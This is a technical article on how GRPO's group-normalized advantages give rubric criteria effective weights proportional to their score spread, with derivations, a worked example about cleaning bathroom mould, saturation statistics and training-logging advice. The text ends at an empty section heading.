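# Implicit criterion weighting by reward variance under group-normalized advantages

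## Rubric scores, response groups and advantages

Implicit criterion weighting by reward variance is a side effect of a common way of training language models. A developer scores each response on several criteria, adds up the scores, and rescales the total relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. Criteria whose scores vary a lot between responses then influence training more than their official weights suggest, and criteria whose scores barely vary influence it less. The effect arises in rubric-based reinforcement learning, which uses a list of written criteria in place of a known right answer. The rescaling comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most common training algorithm in that field. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists nineteen rubric-guided methods, of which eight train with GRPO and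 a ninth with an extension of it.

### Rubrics, criteria and the judge

In reinforcement learning of a language model, the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring responses more probable. This works well for mathematics and code, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the tests. A question about a patient's symptoms has no such check. Responses to such questions have usually been scored by a preference model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference models tend to overfit superficial features like length and formatting and need large volumes of human comparisons.

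A rubric is a list of criteria for a prompt, each a requirement that can be checked in a response without looking at the others. In an example from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and one criterion, worth nine points, is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. The human-written rubrics that Rezaei and colleagues collected average 10.4 criteria per prompt for general questions and 18.0 for expert questions in the sciences and mathematics. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 items per prompt. Shan and Shao see three advantages over a single opaque score: people can see which requirement a response failed, developers can choose which aspects of quality to reward, and the rubric can change along with the model during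 training, without outside supervision.

Each criterion has a stated weight, a number that the rubric's author assigns to it, and the scales vary considerably. Gunjal and colleagues give "Essential" criteria a weight of 1.0, "Important" ones 0.7, "Optional" ones 0.3 and "Pitfall" ones (errors to avoid) 0.9. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes these criteria's point values as running from −10 to 10, with negative points for undesirable behaviour. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights all criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction of criteria that a response meets.

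The judge is the model or program that scores a response on a criterion. In most of this work it is another language model, which reads the prompt, the response and one criterion, and returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues note that their formula also works with continuous scores, and some training set-ups combine a pass/fail check with a graded score.

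Out of the criterion scores the developer has to make one reward. The default, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), is to sum or average them, with weights where the task supplies any. Write $s_{k,i}$ for the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ for the stated weight. The total is then

$$R_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_{k,i}.$$

Published recipes adjust this sum in different ways. Gunjal and colleagues divide it by the sum of the weights, which makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Where some weights are negative, Rezaei and colleagues divide by the sum of the positive ones only. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds the absolute value of a negative weight whenever the response avoids the bad behaviour. These choices mostly don't matter under GRPO, because each one shifts or divides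 every total for a prompt by the same constant, and GRPO's normalization removes both changes. Clipping is an exception. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard reward with a clip to the range from 0 to 1, so all responses whose penalties outweigh their points get zero.

Instead of summing separate criterion scores, a developer can give the judge the whole rubric and have it return a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues tried both methods, and the single rating produced stronger models overall in their medical and science tests. They describe fixed weighted sums as offering more control but sometimes being brittle. With a single rating, there are no separate criterion scores to weight or normalize. Some criteria can still affect the update more than others, but that now depends on how the judge combines them, which the ratings don't show.

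### One GRPO update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO (proximal policy optimization), the previous standard algorithm, that requires fewer computing resources. PPO needs an extra network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the language model. The value model predicts how well a response should score, and the update rewards responses that beat the prediction. GRPO drops the value model and instead compares each response's score with those of the model's other responses to the same prompt.

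An update starts with sampling. The model writes $G$ responses to one prompt, and these form the group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, Gunjal and colleagues groups of 16. The judge scores every response and the weighted sum turns the scores into totals $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean total from each of them and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

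The result $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$. An advantage of 1 means that the response scored one standard deviation above the group mean. Positive advantages reinforce a response and negative ones discourage it. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so eight excellent responses produce about as many negative advantages as eight poor ones.

The last step moves the model's parameters $\theta$. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a response, the gradient of its log-probability is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that token more likely. GRPO weights these directions by the advantage:

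$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \cdot \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t}\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of response $i$, $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, $|y_i|$ is the response's length and $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the token. Every token in a response gets the same $A_i$. If a medical answer has a sound diagnosis and a reckless dosage, the update pushes both up or both down, depending on how the total compares with the group's.

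GRPO's full objective also limits how far a token's probability may move from its value under the model that wrote the responses, and penalizes drift from a reference model. Neither term changes how criteria combine. The limit has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes GRPO as taking only one gradient step before sampling again.

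When every response in a group has the same total, the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) shows the usual fix, a small constant in the denominator, which makes all the advantages zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. According to Wang and colleagues, the training recipes for the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral filter these groups out before the update.

Published formulas also differ in how they compute the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by $G$, which gives the population standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 for a group of two responses with totals 0 and 1. Only the divisor $G-1$ produces these values; dividing by $G$ would give −1 and 1. For a group of eight, the sample standard deviation (divisor $G-1$) is about 7% larger than the population one. This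 factor is the same for every criterion in the group, so it does not affect the balance between them.

### Three places to divide by a standard deviation

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation once, after combining the criterion scores into a total. A developer could also divide earlier or later, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

The developer can normalize scores as early as the individual criterion, by centring and scaling $s_{k,i}$ within the group for each $k$ before multiplying by the stated weights and summing. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) and GDPO (Liu and colleagues) both use this order.

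The total is then normalized within the group, as in the formula for $A_i$ above. Each prompt has a single divisor shared by all the criteria, so the division changes how much prompts count relative to each other but not how much criteria do. After it, every group's advantages have a standard deviation of 1, whether its responses differed by half a point or by twenty.

The last stage where normalization can happen is the whole batch, meaning all the groups that feed one update. Magistral's recipe, as Wang and colleagues describe it, subtracts each group's mean and then divides by a standard deviation computed over the entire minibatch. All prompts share that divisor, so differences in spread between groups remain and only the overall size of the update changes. Liu and colleagues combine two options, adding a batch-wide step after their per-criterion one to keep the advantages from growing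 with the number of criteria.

A developer can also decline to divide at all. Centre-only GRPO uses

$$A_i = R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G),$$

and its best-known form is Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The argument there starts from prompts that are too easy or too hard. Suppose a group of eight in which the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. If one response is correct, the standard deviation is 0.354, and dividing by it multiplies the centred rewards by 2.83. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.535 and the multiplier is 1.87. The lopsided prompt thus gets a boost half as large again for no reason except its lopsidedness, which the paper calls a question-level difficulty bias. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, $1/|y_i|$, on the ground that it penalizes long wrong answers too little and so encourages them.

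The supporting experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the MATH set of competition questions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward gains slowed. Under Dr. GRPO, this stopped, incorrect responses became much shorter, and accuracy held up. This is weak evidence about the standard deviation alone, because Dr. GRPO removes division by both response length and the standard deviation, and removing the length division most directly explains the length result. The experiment also used a single right-or-wrong reward, so it doesn't show what happens with rubrics that have several criteria. OLMo 3 also omits the standard deviation, according to Wang and colleagues, as does DeepSeek-V3.2, according to Liu and colleagues.

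For a rubric, centre-only GRPO has the same limitation as dividing by the group or batch standard deviation. It changes how much a prompt counts in the batch, but the criteria within the total keep the proportions they had in the raw scores.

### A running example

The calculations from here on use one invented prompt. A user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and the model writes eight responses. The rubric has three criteria. The judge grades quality from 0 to 10. The safety warning and clear layout criteria are pass or fail, scored 1 or 0, and a response passes the safety criterion if it warns against mixing bleach with acidic cleaners. The rubric's author considers the three criteria equally important and gives each a stated weight of 1.

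| Criterion | Stated weight | Resp. 1 | Resp. 2 | Resp. 3 | Resp. 4 | Resp. 5 | Resp. 6 | Resp. 7 | Resp. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (0 to 10) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Safety warning (0/1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear layout (0/1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All standard deviations are sample standard deviations, with divisor $G-1$, here 7.

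A real rubric would have more than three criteria, but the mixture of scales is realistic. In one of their tasks, Liu and colleagues train a model to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a pass/fail reward for format.

The table is designed so that the four responses with a clear layout have the four lowest quality grades, and response 4, which has the highest, is the only one without the safety warning. A model therefore cannot learn from this group to improve on both layout and quality at once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that under a weighted sum, a response can miss a critical requirement and make up the lost reward on other criteria. Response 4 can do this with its nine points for quality.

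## Measuring the weight each criterion really carries

A short calculation combines a criterion's stated weight and the spread of its scores within a group into one number that measures the criterion's influence on the update.

### Splitting the advantage into criteria

Let $m_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of criterion $k$'s scores within a group, and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the totals. The total is a weighted sum, so a response's distance from the group's mean total is a weighted sum as well:

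$$R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(s_{k,i} - m_k).$$

Dividing both sides by $\sigma_R$ gives the advantage. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\sigma_k$ then gives

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\; z_{k,i}, \qquad z_{k,i} = \frac{s_{k,i} - m_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The standardized score $z_{k,i}$ is the number of standard deviations by which response $i$ lies above or below the group's average on criterion $k$. Standardized scores have the same spread for every criterion, so criteria differ in influence only through the factor in front of them, $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$, which is the effective weight. If all responses score the same on a criterion, its standardized score is undefined, but its term in the first equation is zero, so it can be left out.

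The identity is exact for groups of any size. The ratio of two effective weights is $w_j\sigma_j / w_k\sigma_k$, because $\sigma_R$ appears in both and cancels. The imbalance therefore arises in the weighted sum of scores, before the division by $\sigma_R$.

In the bathroom-tile example, the totals have a standard deviation of 1.81. The last column gives each criterion's correlation with the advantage, which the next part explains.

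| Criterion | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight | Share of the sum of effective weights | Correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 2.45 | 1.36 | 73% | +0.98 |
| Safety warning | 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 11% | −0.47 |
| Clear layout | 1 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 16% | −0.81 |

Effective weights usually sum to more than 1, so the share is easier to compare between groups. Quality carries nearly seven times the weight of the warning, although the rubric's author wanted them equal. The advantages that result are:

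| | Resp. 1 | Resp. 2 | Resp. 3 | Resp. 4 | Resp. 5 | Resp. 6 | Resp. 7 | Resp. 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Advantage | −1.59 | +1.18 | +0.07 | +1.18 | −1.04 | +0.62 | −0.48 | +0.07 |

Response 4, the only one without a warning about bleach, ties for the highest advantage. In the identity, its quality grade contributes +1.94, the missing warning −0.48 and the unclear layout −0.28. GRPO reinforces it exactly as much as response 2, which includes the warning but scores one point lower on quality.

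*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image captioners with several rewards, proves in general that responses with equal totals get equal advantages, whatever their scores on each criterion. The eight tile responses have eight different score combinations but only six different totals. Liu and colleagues counted distinct advantage values as the number of responses or rewards grew. Both standard GRPO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation kept far fewer of them than per-criterion normalization did.

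An effective weight measures how much a criterion usually contributes to the differences between responses, not how much a single miss lowers the reward. Missing either the warning or the clear layout lowers the reward by one point, or 0.55 in units of advantage. The warning has the lower effective weight because only one response in eight misses it. The next section discusses whether that is a fault.

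### Correlation with the advantage

A criterion with a positive stated weight never has a negative effective weight, but an update can still lower scores on that criterion. In the tile example, the four responses with a clear layout have an average advantage of −0.76, so training on this group makes clear layouts less likely. To detect this, a developer needs the correlation between the criterion's scores and the advantages.

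Ichihara and colleagues give the formula as Theorem 1 of their MO-GRPO paper. For an unweighted sum of criteria under standard GRPO,

$$\operatorname{Corr}(s_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + X_k}{\sigma_R\,\sigma_k}, \qquad X_k = \sum_{j \neq k} \operatorname{Cov}(s_j, s_k).$$

The covariance term $X_k$ measures how the criterion varies with the others. If the criterion is uncorrelated with the rest, $X_k$ is zero and the correlation reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma_R$, which is the effective weight for a stated weight of 1. Ichihara and colleagues describe the theorem in words as this ratio, which is accurate only when the criteria are uncorrelated. Their example satisfies this condition because it uses two independent rewards, with standard deviations of 1 and 5, for which the formula gives correlations with the advantage of 0.20 and 0.98.

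With stated weights included, the same result takes a more readable form. Write $e_k$ for the effective weight of criterion $k$ and $\rho_{jk}$ for the correlation between two criteria:

$$\operatorname{Corr}(s_k, A) = e_k + \sum_{j \neq k} e_j\,\rho_{jk}.$$

A criterion's correlation with the advantage is its own effective weight plus the sum of every other criterion's effective weight times its correlation with that criterion. For the clear layout criterion, its own weight contributes 0.30. Quality has an effective weight of 1.36 and a correlation of −0.87 with layout, so it contributes −1.18. The warning criterion contributes 0.07, for a total of −0.81. The total is negative even though layout has a positive weight, because quality has a much larger weight and happened to be negatively correlated with layout.

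The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the formula also holds exactly in a group of eight if the group's own sample standard deviations and covariances replace the true ones. The assumption still matters because, as Ichihara and colleagues remark, the correlation in a finite group is random and varies from group to group.

Theorem 3 in the paper's appendix is the counterpart for the centre-only advantages of Dr. GRPO. Its denominator writes out the variance of the total as a sum of variances and covariances, but it still equals $\sigma_R\sigma_k$. The value is therefore identical, as expected, because dividing one variable by a positive constant doesn't change a correlation.

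The formulas also show why raising a dominant criterion's stated weight barely increases its effective weight. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives this for language-model agents that receive an extra reward at every step. Once the extra reward accounts for most of the spread within the group, its coefficient cancels out of the advantage. In the tile example, doubling the stated weight of quality raises its correlation with the advantage only from 0.98 to 0.997. The doubling mostly reduces the effective weight of the other criteria, with the warning's falling from 0.20 to 0.08.

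### What the shared divisor does change

The divisor $\sigma_R$ sets how much each prompt counts, and *CorrGRPO* (2026) analyses it by writing out the variance of the total. With stated weights, this is

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sum_{k} w_k^2\,\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k \operatorname{Cov}(s_j, s_k).$$

Criteria that rise and fall together increase the divisor and so weaken the group's advantages, while criteria that oppose each other have the reverse effect. In the tile example, the three variances sum to 6.41 and the covariances subtract 3.14. If the criteria had the same spreads but were uncorrelated, the divisor would be 2.53, so the conflict between quality and the other two makes every point count 40% more. *CorrGRPO* also observes that a single reward on a large scale can dominate the divisor, and proposes using correlations instead of covariances in that case. This changes the strength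 of a prompt's update but not the ratio between its criteria, because the centred total stays the same.

A group whose responses barely differ still gets a full-strength update. If all eight tile responses score 8 for quality and include the warning, but only four have a clear layout, the totals differ by at most one point and the divisor falls to 0.53. The four clear responses get advantages of +0.94 and the others get −0.94. A clear layout added 0.55 to a response's advantage in the original group and now adds 1.87, with the same rubric and stated weight.

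Groups of two are the extreme case, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. A lead of a hundredth of a point therefore produces the same advantages as a lead of nine points.

In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation only partly equalizes the criteria. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's update for a pass/fail reward is largest when half the responses succeed. In a group of eight, the absolute advantages add up to 7.5 with four passes and 4.9 with one, a ratio of about 1.5. Without the division, the sums would be 4 and 1.75, a ratio of about 2.3.

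Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies small reward differences in nearly tied groups. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that this helps when the differences are real and hurts when they are mostly noise, so the effect depends on the reward. Its experiments are consistent with this. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when the reward was a preference model, but made little difference on mathematics problems, where answers are simply right or wrong.

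Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report related evidence for rubrics in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. They train one 8-billion-parameter model alternately to answer prompts and to write the rubrics for them. Their method leaves a group out of the update when its rewards barely vary or most of its responses tie. When they put these groups back in, the average score over eight benchmarks fell from 73.0 to 70.8. Groups whose rewards are all equal have zero advantages either way, so the drop probably came from near-ties, where dividing by the group's standard deviation magnified tiny reward differences, although the experiment doesn't isolate them.

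### Why some criteria spread more than others

The most visible cause of unequal spread is the scoring range. Scores from 0 to 10 can vary by ten points, while pass/fail scores can vary by only one. In Ichihara and colleagues' English-to-Chinese translation tasks, the standard deviation of TRank, a readability score, was between 11 and 24 times that of BLEURT, an accuracy score, for literary, social-media and speech texts. These figures pool many source texts, so they only approximate the spread within a group.

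Criteria with similar ranges can still have different spreads. For Japanese, the same paper used a readability score, jReadability, whose averages were fairly close to BLEURT's (both between 0.4 and 0.75), but whose standard deviation was 2.2 to 3.4 times as large.

Putting every criterion on a scale from 0 to 1 can overcorrect the weights. If the quality grades in the tile example are divided by 10, the effective weights become 0.46 for quality, 0.66 for the warning and 1.00 for layout. Quality goes from the strongest criterion to the weakest, and its correlation with the advantage changes from +0.98 to −0.80. Response 4 drops from a tie for first place to last, with an advantage of −1.92. Ichihara and colleagues prove more generally that, under GRPO and Dr. GRPO, multiplying one criterion by a positive constant can reverse the order of two responses that are each better on a different criterion.

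Averaging also narrows a score's spread. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn music files into readable code. One reward measures whether the code reproduces the music, and another measures readability as the average of twelve yes/no checks. If each check passed half the time, independently of the others, a single check would have a standard deviation of 0.50 and the average of twelve only 0.14. A plain sum of the two rewards would therefore give readability a small effective weight just because it averages many checks. *DECOMPOSER* avoids this by normalizing the two rewards separately.

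*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured this narrowing on rubrics. The criteria fell into five categories, such as accuracy and communication quality, and the paper compared each category's variance within groups with that of the overall weighted average. The overall average had the lowest variance, 0.10. The paper concludes that averaging weakens the learning signal. That holds for centre-only advantages, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the size of the signal. The division doesn't recover the information about which category a response did well on.

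Pass rates also make spread unequal, even among criteria on the same scale. A pass/fail criterion that responses pass with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.22 at 95%. By the identity, a criterion that the model nearly always meets carries less than half the weight of one that it meets half the time. The formula is symmetric, so a criterion that the model nearly always fails loses just as much weight.

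Those are long-run figures. In a single group of $n$ responses, of which $a$ pass and $b$ fail, the sample standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{ab}{n(n-1)}},$$

which *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives for groups of right and wrong answers. The formula gives the 0.35 and 0.53 of the tile example. No group of eight can have a standard deviation of 0.22. At a pass rate of 95%, a criterion has a standard deviation of 0 in most groups and at least 0.35 in the rest.

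That leads to the criteria that don't vary at all. If responses pass independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses shows some variation on the criterion with probability

$$1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}.$$

| Pass rate | Long-run standard deviation | Groups that vary, $G=8$ | Groups that vary, $G=16$ | Groups that vary, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 99% | >99% | >99% |
| 80% | 0.40 | 83% | 97% | >99% |
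| 95% | 0.22 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 99% | 0.10 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 99.5% | 0.07 | 4% | 8% | 27% |

With groups of eight, a safety criterion that the model meets 99.5% of the time gives a signal in only about one group in 25. In the other 24, all eight responses get the same score, so the criterion can't affect the update. Raising its stated weight doesn't help in those groups, since a constant cancels under any weight, as *RuACT* (2026) notes. Per-criterion normalization doesn't help either, because the scores have no spread to scale up. Larger groups do help, but they require more sampling and more judge calls.

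### How often criteria saturate in practice

*RuACT* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on medical questions and counted saturated criteria directly across 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs. All responses passed the criterion in 35.69% of pairs, and all failed it in 25.19%, so about 61% of pairs had no influence on the update when measured. Both kinds of saturation appeared in 75% of groups.

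When all responses failed a criterion, the model rarely produced the required behaviour. Drawing up to 64 fresh responses yielded a pass for only 21% of these criteria, so a larger group would not have helped with most of them. Stating the requirement in the prompt raised the pass rate on a sample of 100 from about 1% to 91%. When all responses passed a criterion, the scoring was often too coarse. A separate judge, asked to grade the same responses from 0 to 1 on the same criterion, found differences in 71% of cases. This judge is also a language model, so some of those differences may be noise.

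Chen and colleagues measured saturation of the whole reward. Their judge reads the full rubric and returns one score, so a group counts as saturated only if all eight responses get the same score. At each checkpoint, they used the same 100 prompts to test a training scheme that alternates between answering and rubric writing on a fixed schedule. Between 27% and 32% of groups were saturated up to step 800, and 44% at step 1,000. Under their own method, which switches to rubric writing when rewards saturate, 24.5% of 32,653 groups were saturated, and the share did not rise during training. But the average standard deviation within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. Advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, so a given difference in score produces a larger advantage when that deviation is smaller.

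In 95.5% of the fully tied groups, every response scored at least 0.8, and in only 2.2%, every response scored 0.2 or less. *RuACT* found far more criteria that every response failed. The two results are compatible because an overall score ties near zero only if the responses fail almost every criterion, whereas all of them can easily fail a single demanding one. The overall tie rate can therefore be moderate even when most individual criteria give every response in a group the same score.

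Evidence on how saturation changes during training is mixed. In *RuACT*, the saturated share stayed between 59% and 61% at every checkpoint shown from a 200-step run. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that some criteria reach full marks on every response while others still separate the responses. Their method replaces only the criteria that every response fully meets, using new ones that capture differences between the current responses. It keeps criteria on which every response scores low, since these may mark a requirement that the model has yet to meet. Models trained this way to write video scripts outscored one trained with fixed rubrics, by 3.82 points on a 100-point scale when the new criteria penalized observed flaws and by 1.98 points when they rewarded desired qualities.

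### What to log during training

If the judge scores each criterion separately, measuring effective weights needs no extra judge calls. The developer only has to save those scores before the weighted sum combines them. If the judge gives a single rating for the whole rubric, the developer can log only the spread of that rating and the share of tied groups.

For each group and each criterion, the developer computes $w_k\sigma_k$ and divides it by the sum over all criteria, which gives the share in the tile table. Shares are safer to average over groups than effective weights, because $\sigma_R$ can be very small when criteria oppose each other, and a few such groups would dominate an average of effective weights. At the extreme, the totals tie although the criteria differ, for instance when half the responses have only the warning and the other half only the clear layout. All advantages in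 these groups are zero, so they are worth counting separately.

Each criterion's share is easier to interpret alongside the proportion of groups in which the criterion varied at all, with all-pass and all-fail groups counted separately. A mean standard deviation of 0.18 could come from a criterion that separates responses a little in every group, or from one that splits them evenly in a third of the groups and does not vary in the rest. For graded criteria, "varied" needs a threshold. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) has a workable rule that counts a criterion as active if its standard deviation exceeds 5% of its scoring range, at least six of eight responses have a valid score, and the judge's reliability on it is at least 0.8. The 5% threshold has no effect on pass/fail criteria, because one differing response in a group of eight already puts the standard deviation above it.

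The last quantity to log is each criterion's correlation with the advantage. It should be computed within each group, skipping groups where either the criterion or the total is constant, and then averaged over the batch. A single group gives a noisy estimate, because the correlation between two unrelated sets of eight scores is typically about 0.38 away from zero. Averaging over 64 groups reduces the error to about 0.05. A criterion with a low share and a correlation near zero is no longer being trained. One with a low share and a clearly negative correlation, like the layout criterion in the tile example, is being outweighed by a stronger criterion, and the model is likely to get worse at it.

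Many rubrics are specific to a prompt, so no criterion recurs often enough to track by name. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* tracks categories instead, computing the variance of each category's score within every group and then averaging over prompts. For rubrics like those of Gunjal and colleagues, the labels "Essential", "Important", "Optional" and "Pitfall" would serve as the categories.

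All of these figures should be plotted over the whole run, not just measured at the first step, because effective weights change while the rubric stays fixed. If the tile model learned to give consistently good answers and the spread in quality fell from 2.45 to 0.5, quality and layout would carry about equal weight, and a further fall would give layout more weight than quality.

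## Deciding whether unequal influence is a fault

GRPO may be following the stated weights exactly even when a criterion's small effective weight makes it look neglected. To tell whether the criterion is actually neglected, a developer needs to know which objective the update optimizes, and that depends on where the division by a standard deviation happens.

### The objective behind each order of operations

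For a rubric of pass/fail criteria, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model's response to a given prompt passes criterion $k$. The expected total under the stated weights is $\sum_k w_k p_k$. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that, for a single pass/fail reward, the average centre-only GRPO update is the gradient of the pass rate times $(G-1)/G$. That factor is the same for every criterion, so the average update for a rubric is proportional to $\sum_k w_k \nabla p_k$, the gradient of the expected total. One percentage point of improvement therefore counts the same on any two criteria with equal stated weights, however much their scores vary.

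A low-variance criterion still produces only a small update, because its gradient $\nabla p_k$ is usually small. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the centre-only update for a group as the variance of its pass/fail scores times a contrast, which is the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. The variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so with contrasts of similar size, the update at 95% is about a fifth as large. At that pass rate, few failures remain for the model to learn from, and a small change in its parameters can raise the pass rate only slightly.

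Within a prompt, standard GRPO's update points in the same direction as the centre-only update, because all criteria share one divisor.

Per-criterion normalization climbs a different objective. For large groups, the standardized score of a pass/fail criterion follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$ instead of $p_k$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k} &= \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_k}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}\\
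&= \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\\
&= \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{s_k-p_k}{\sigma_k}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line applies the chain rule. The second uses the standard deviation of a pass/fail score, $\sigma_k=\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$, and the usual formula for the gradient of an expected reward. The third subtracts $p_k$, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged because log-probability gradients average to zero. With stated weights $w_k$, the full objective is $\sum_k w_k\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}$.

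Davis and Recht (2025) give essentially this derivation for one pass/fail reward in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) arrives at the same function. Extending the derivation to each criterion of a rubric is an inference from their result, and it holds because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The derivation assumes that the responses come from the model being updated, that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the long-run values, and that the update isn't divided by response length. For graded scores, the average update is the gradient of the mean score, divided by $\sigma_k$, which in general isn't the gradient of any simple function of the mean.

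The table shows how much a gain of one percentage point counts, relative to the same gain at a pass rate of 50%. Rates of 20%, 5% and 1% give the same values as 80%, 95% and 99%.

| Pass rate | Centre-only | Per-criterion, large groups | Per-criterion, $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 95% | 1 | 2.29 | 1.33 |
| 99% | 1 | 5.03 | 1.41 |

The last column applies Bay and Yearick's exact formula for the expected update. In a group of eight, all the responses often get the same score on a criterion with a 95% pass rate, and the average update is only 54% of its large-group size, compared with 93% for a criterion with a 50% pass rate. Reaching 95% of the large-group size at a 95% pass rate would take 69 responses per prompt. The ratio stays below about 1.43 in groups of eight and 1.08 in groups of four, however high the pass rate. For pass/fail criteria in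 small groups, per-criterion normalization therefore departs only modestly from the stated weights on average. Normalization makes a much larger difference when criteria use different scales.

### The case for leaving variance alone

The main argument for accepting unequal influence is headroom, the distance between a criterion's pass rate and 100%. With a stated weight of 1, a criterion at 95% can add at most 0.05 to the expected total, while one at 50% can add 0.50. Suppose an update raises the weaker criterion from 50% to 56% and lowers the stronger from 95% to 91%. The expected total rises by 0.02, but the arcsine objective falls because the gain adds 0.120 and the loss subtracts 0.158. A developer who meant the stated weights literally would want this update, and per-criterion normalization in large groups would work against it. In groups of eight, normalization favors the stronger criterion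 less, so the update would still count as a slight improvement.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much of the update such a reweighting shifts, although they compared prompts instead of criteria. They used 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a success rate from 64 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update without dividing by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, their share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

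Preserving the stated reward values can matter in itself. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies models that learn to predict uncertain outcomes. Dividing by the group's standard deviation overstates the advantage of overconfident predictions, so the model becomes overconfident. Updates that only subtract the group mean are approximately unbiased, and in the paper's experiments they produced calibrated predictions. By analogy, if physicians have carefully decided that one criterion deserves ten points and another two, any rescaling by spread replaces their weighting with one that depends on how much the current model's scores vary.

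Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling over the plain pass rate. They also say the choice doesn't change the optimum if the model is flexible enough, since every increasing function of the pass rate is highest at 100%. The same is true with several criteria if one response can satisfy them all. When criteria compete and the model can't reach 100% on all of them, the rescaling affects which compromise it learns.

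### The case against leaving variance alone

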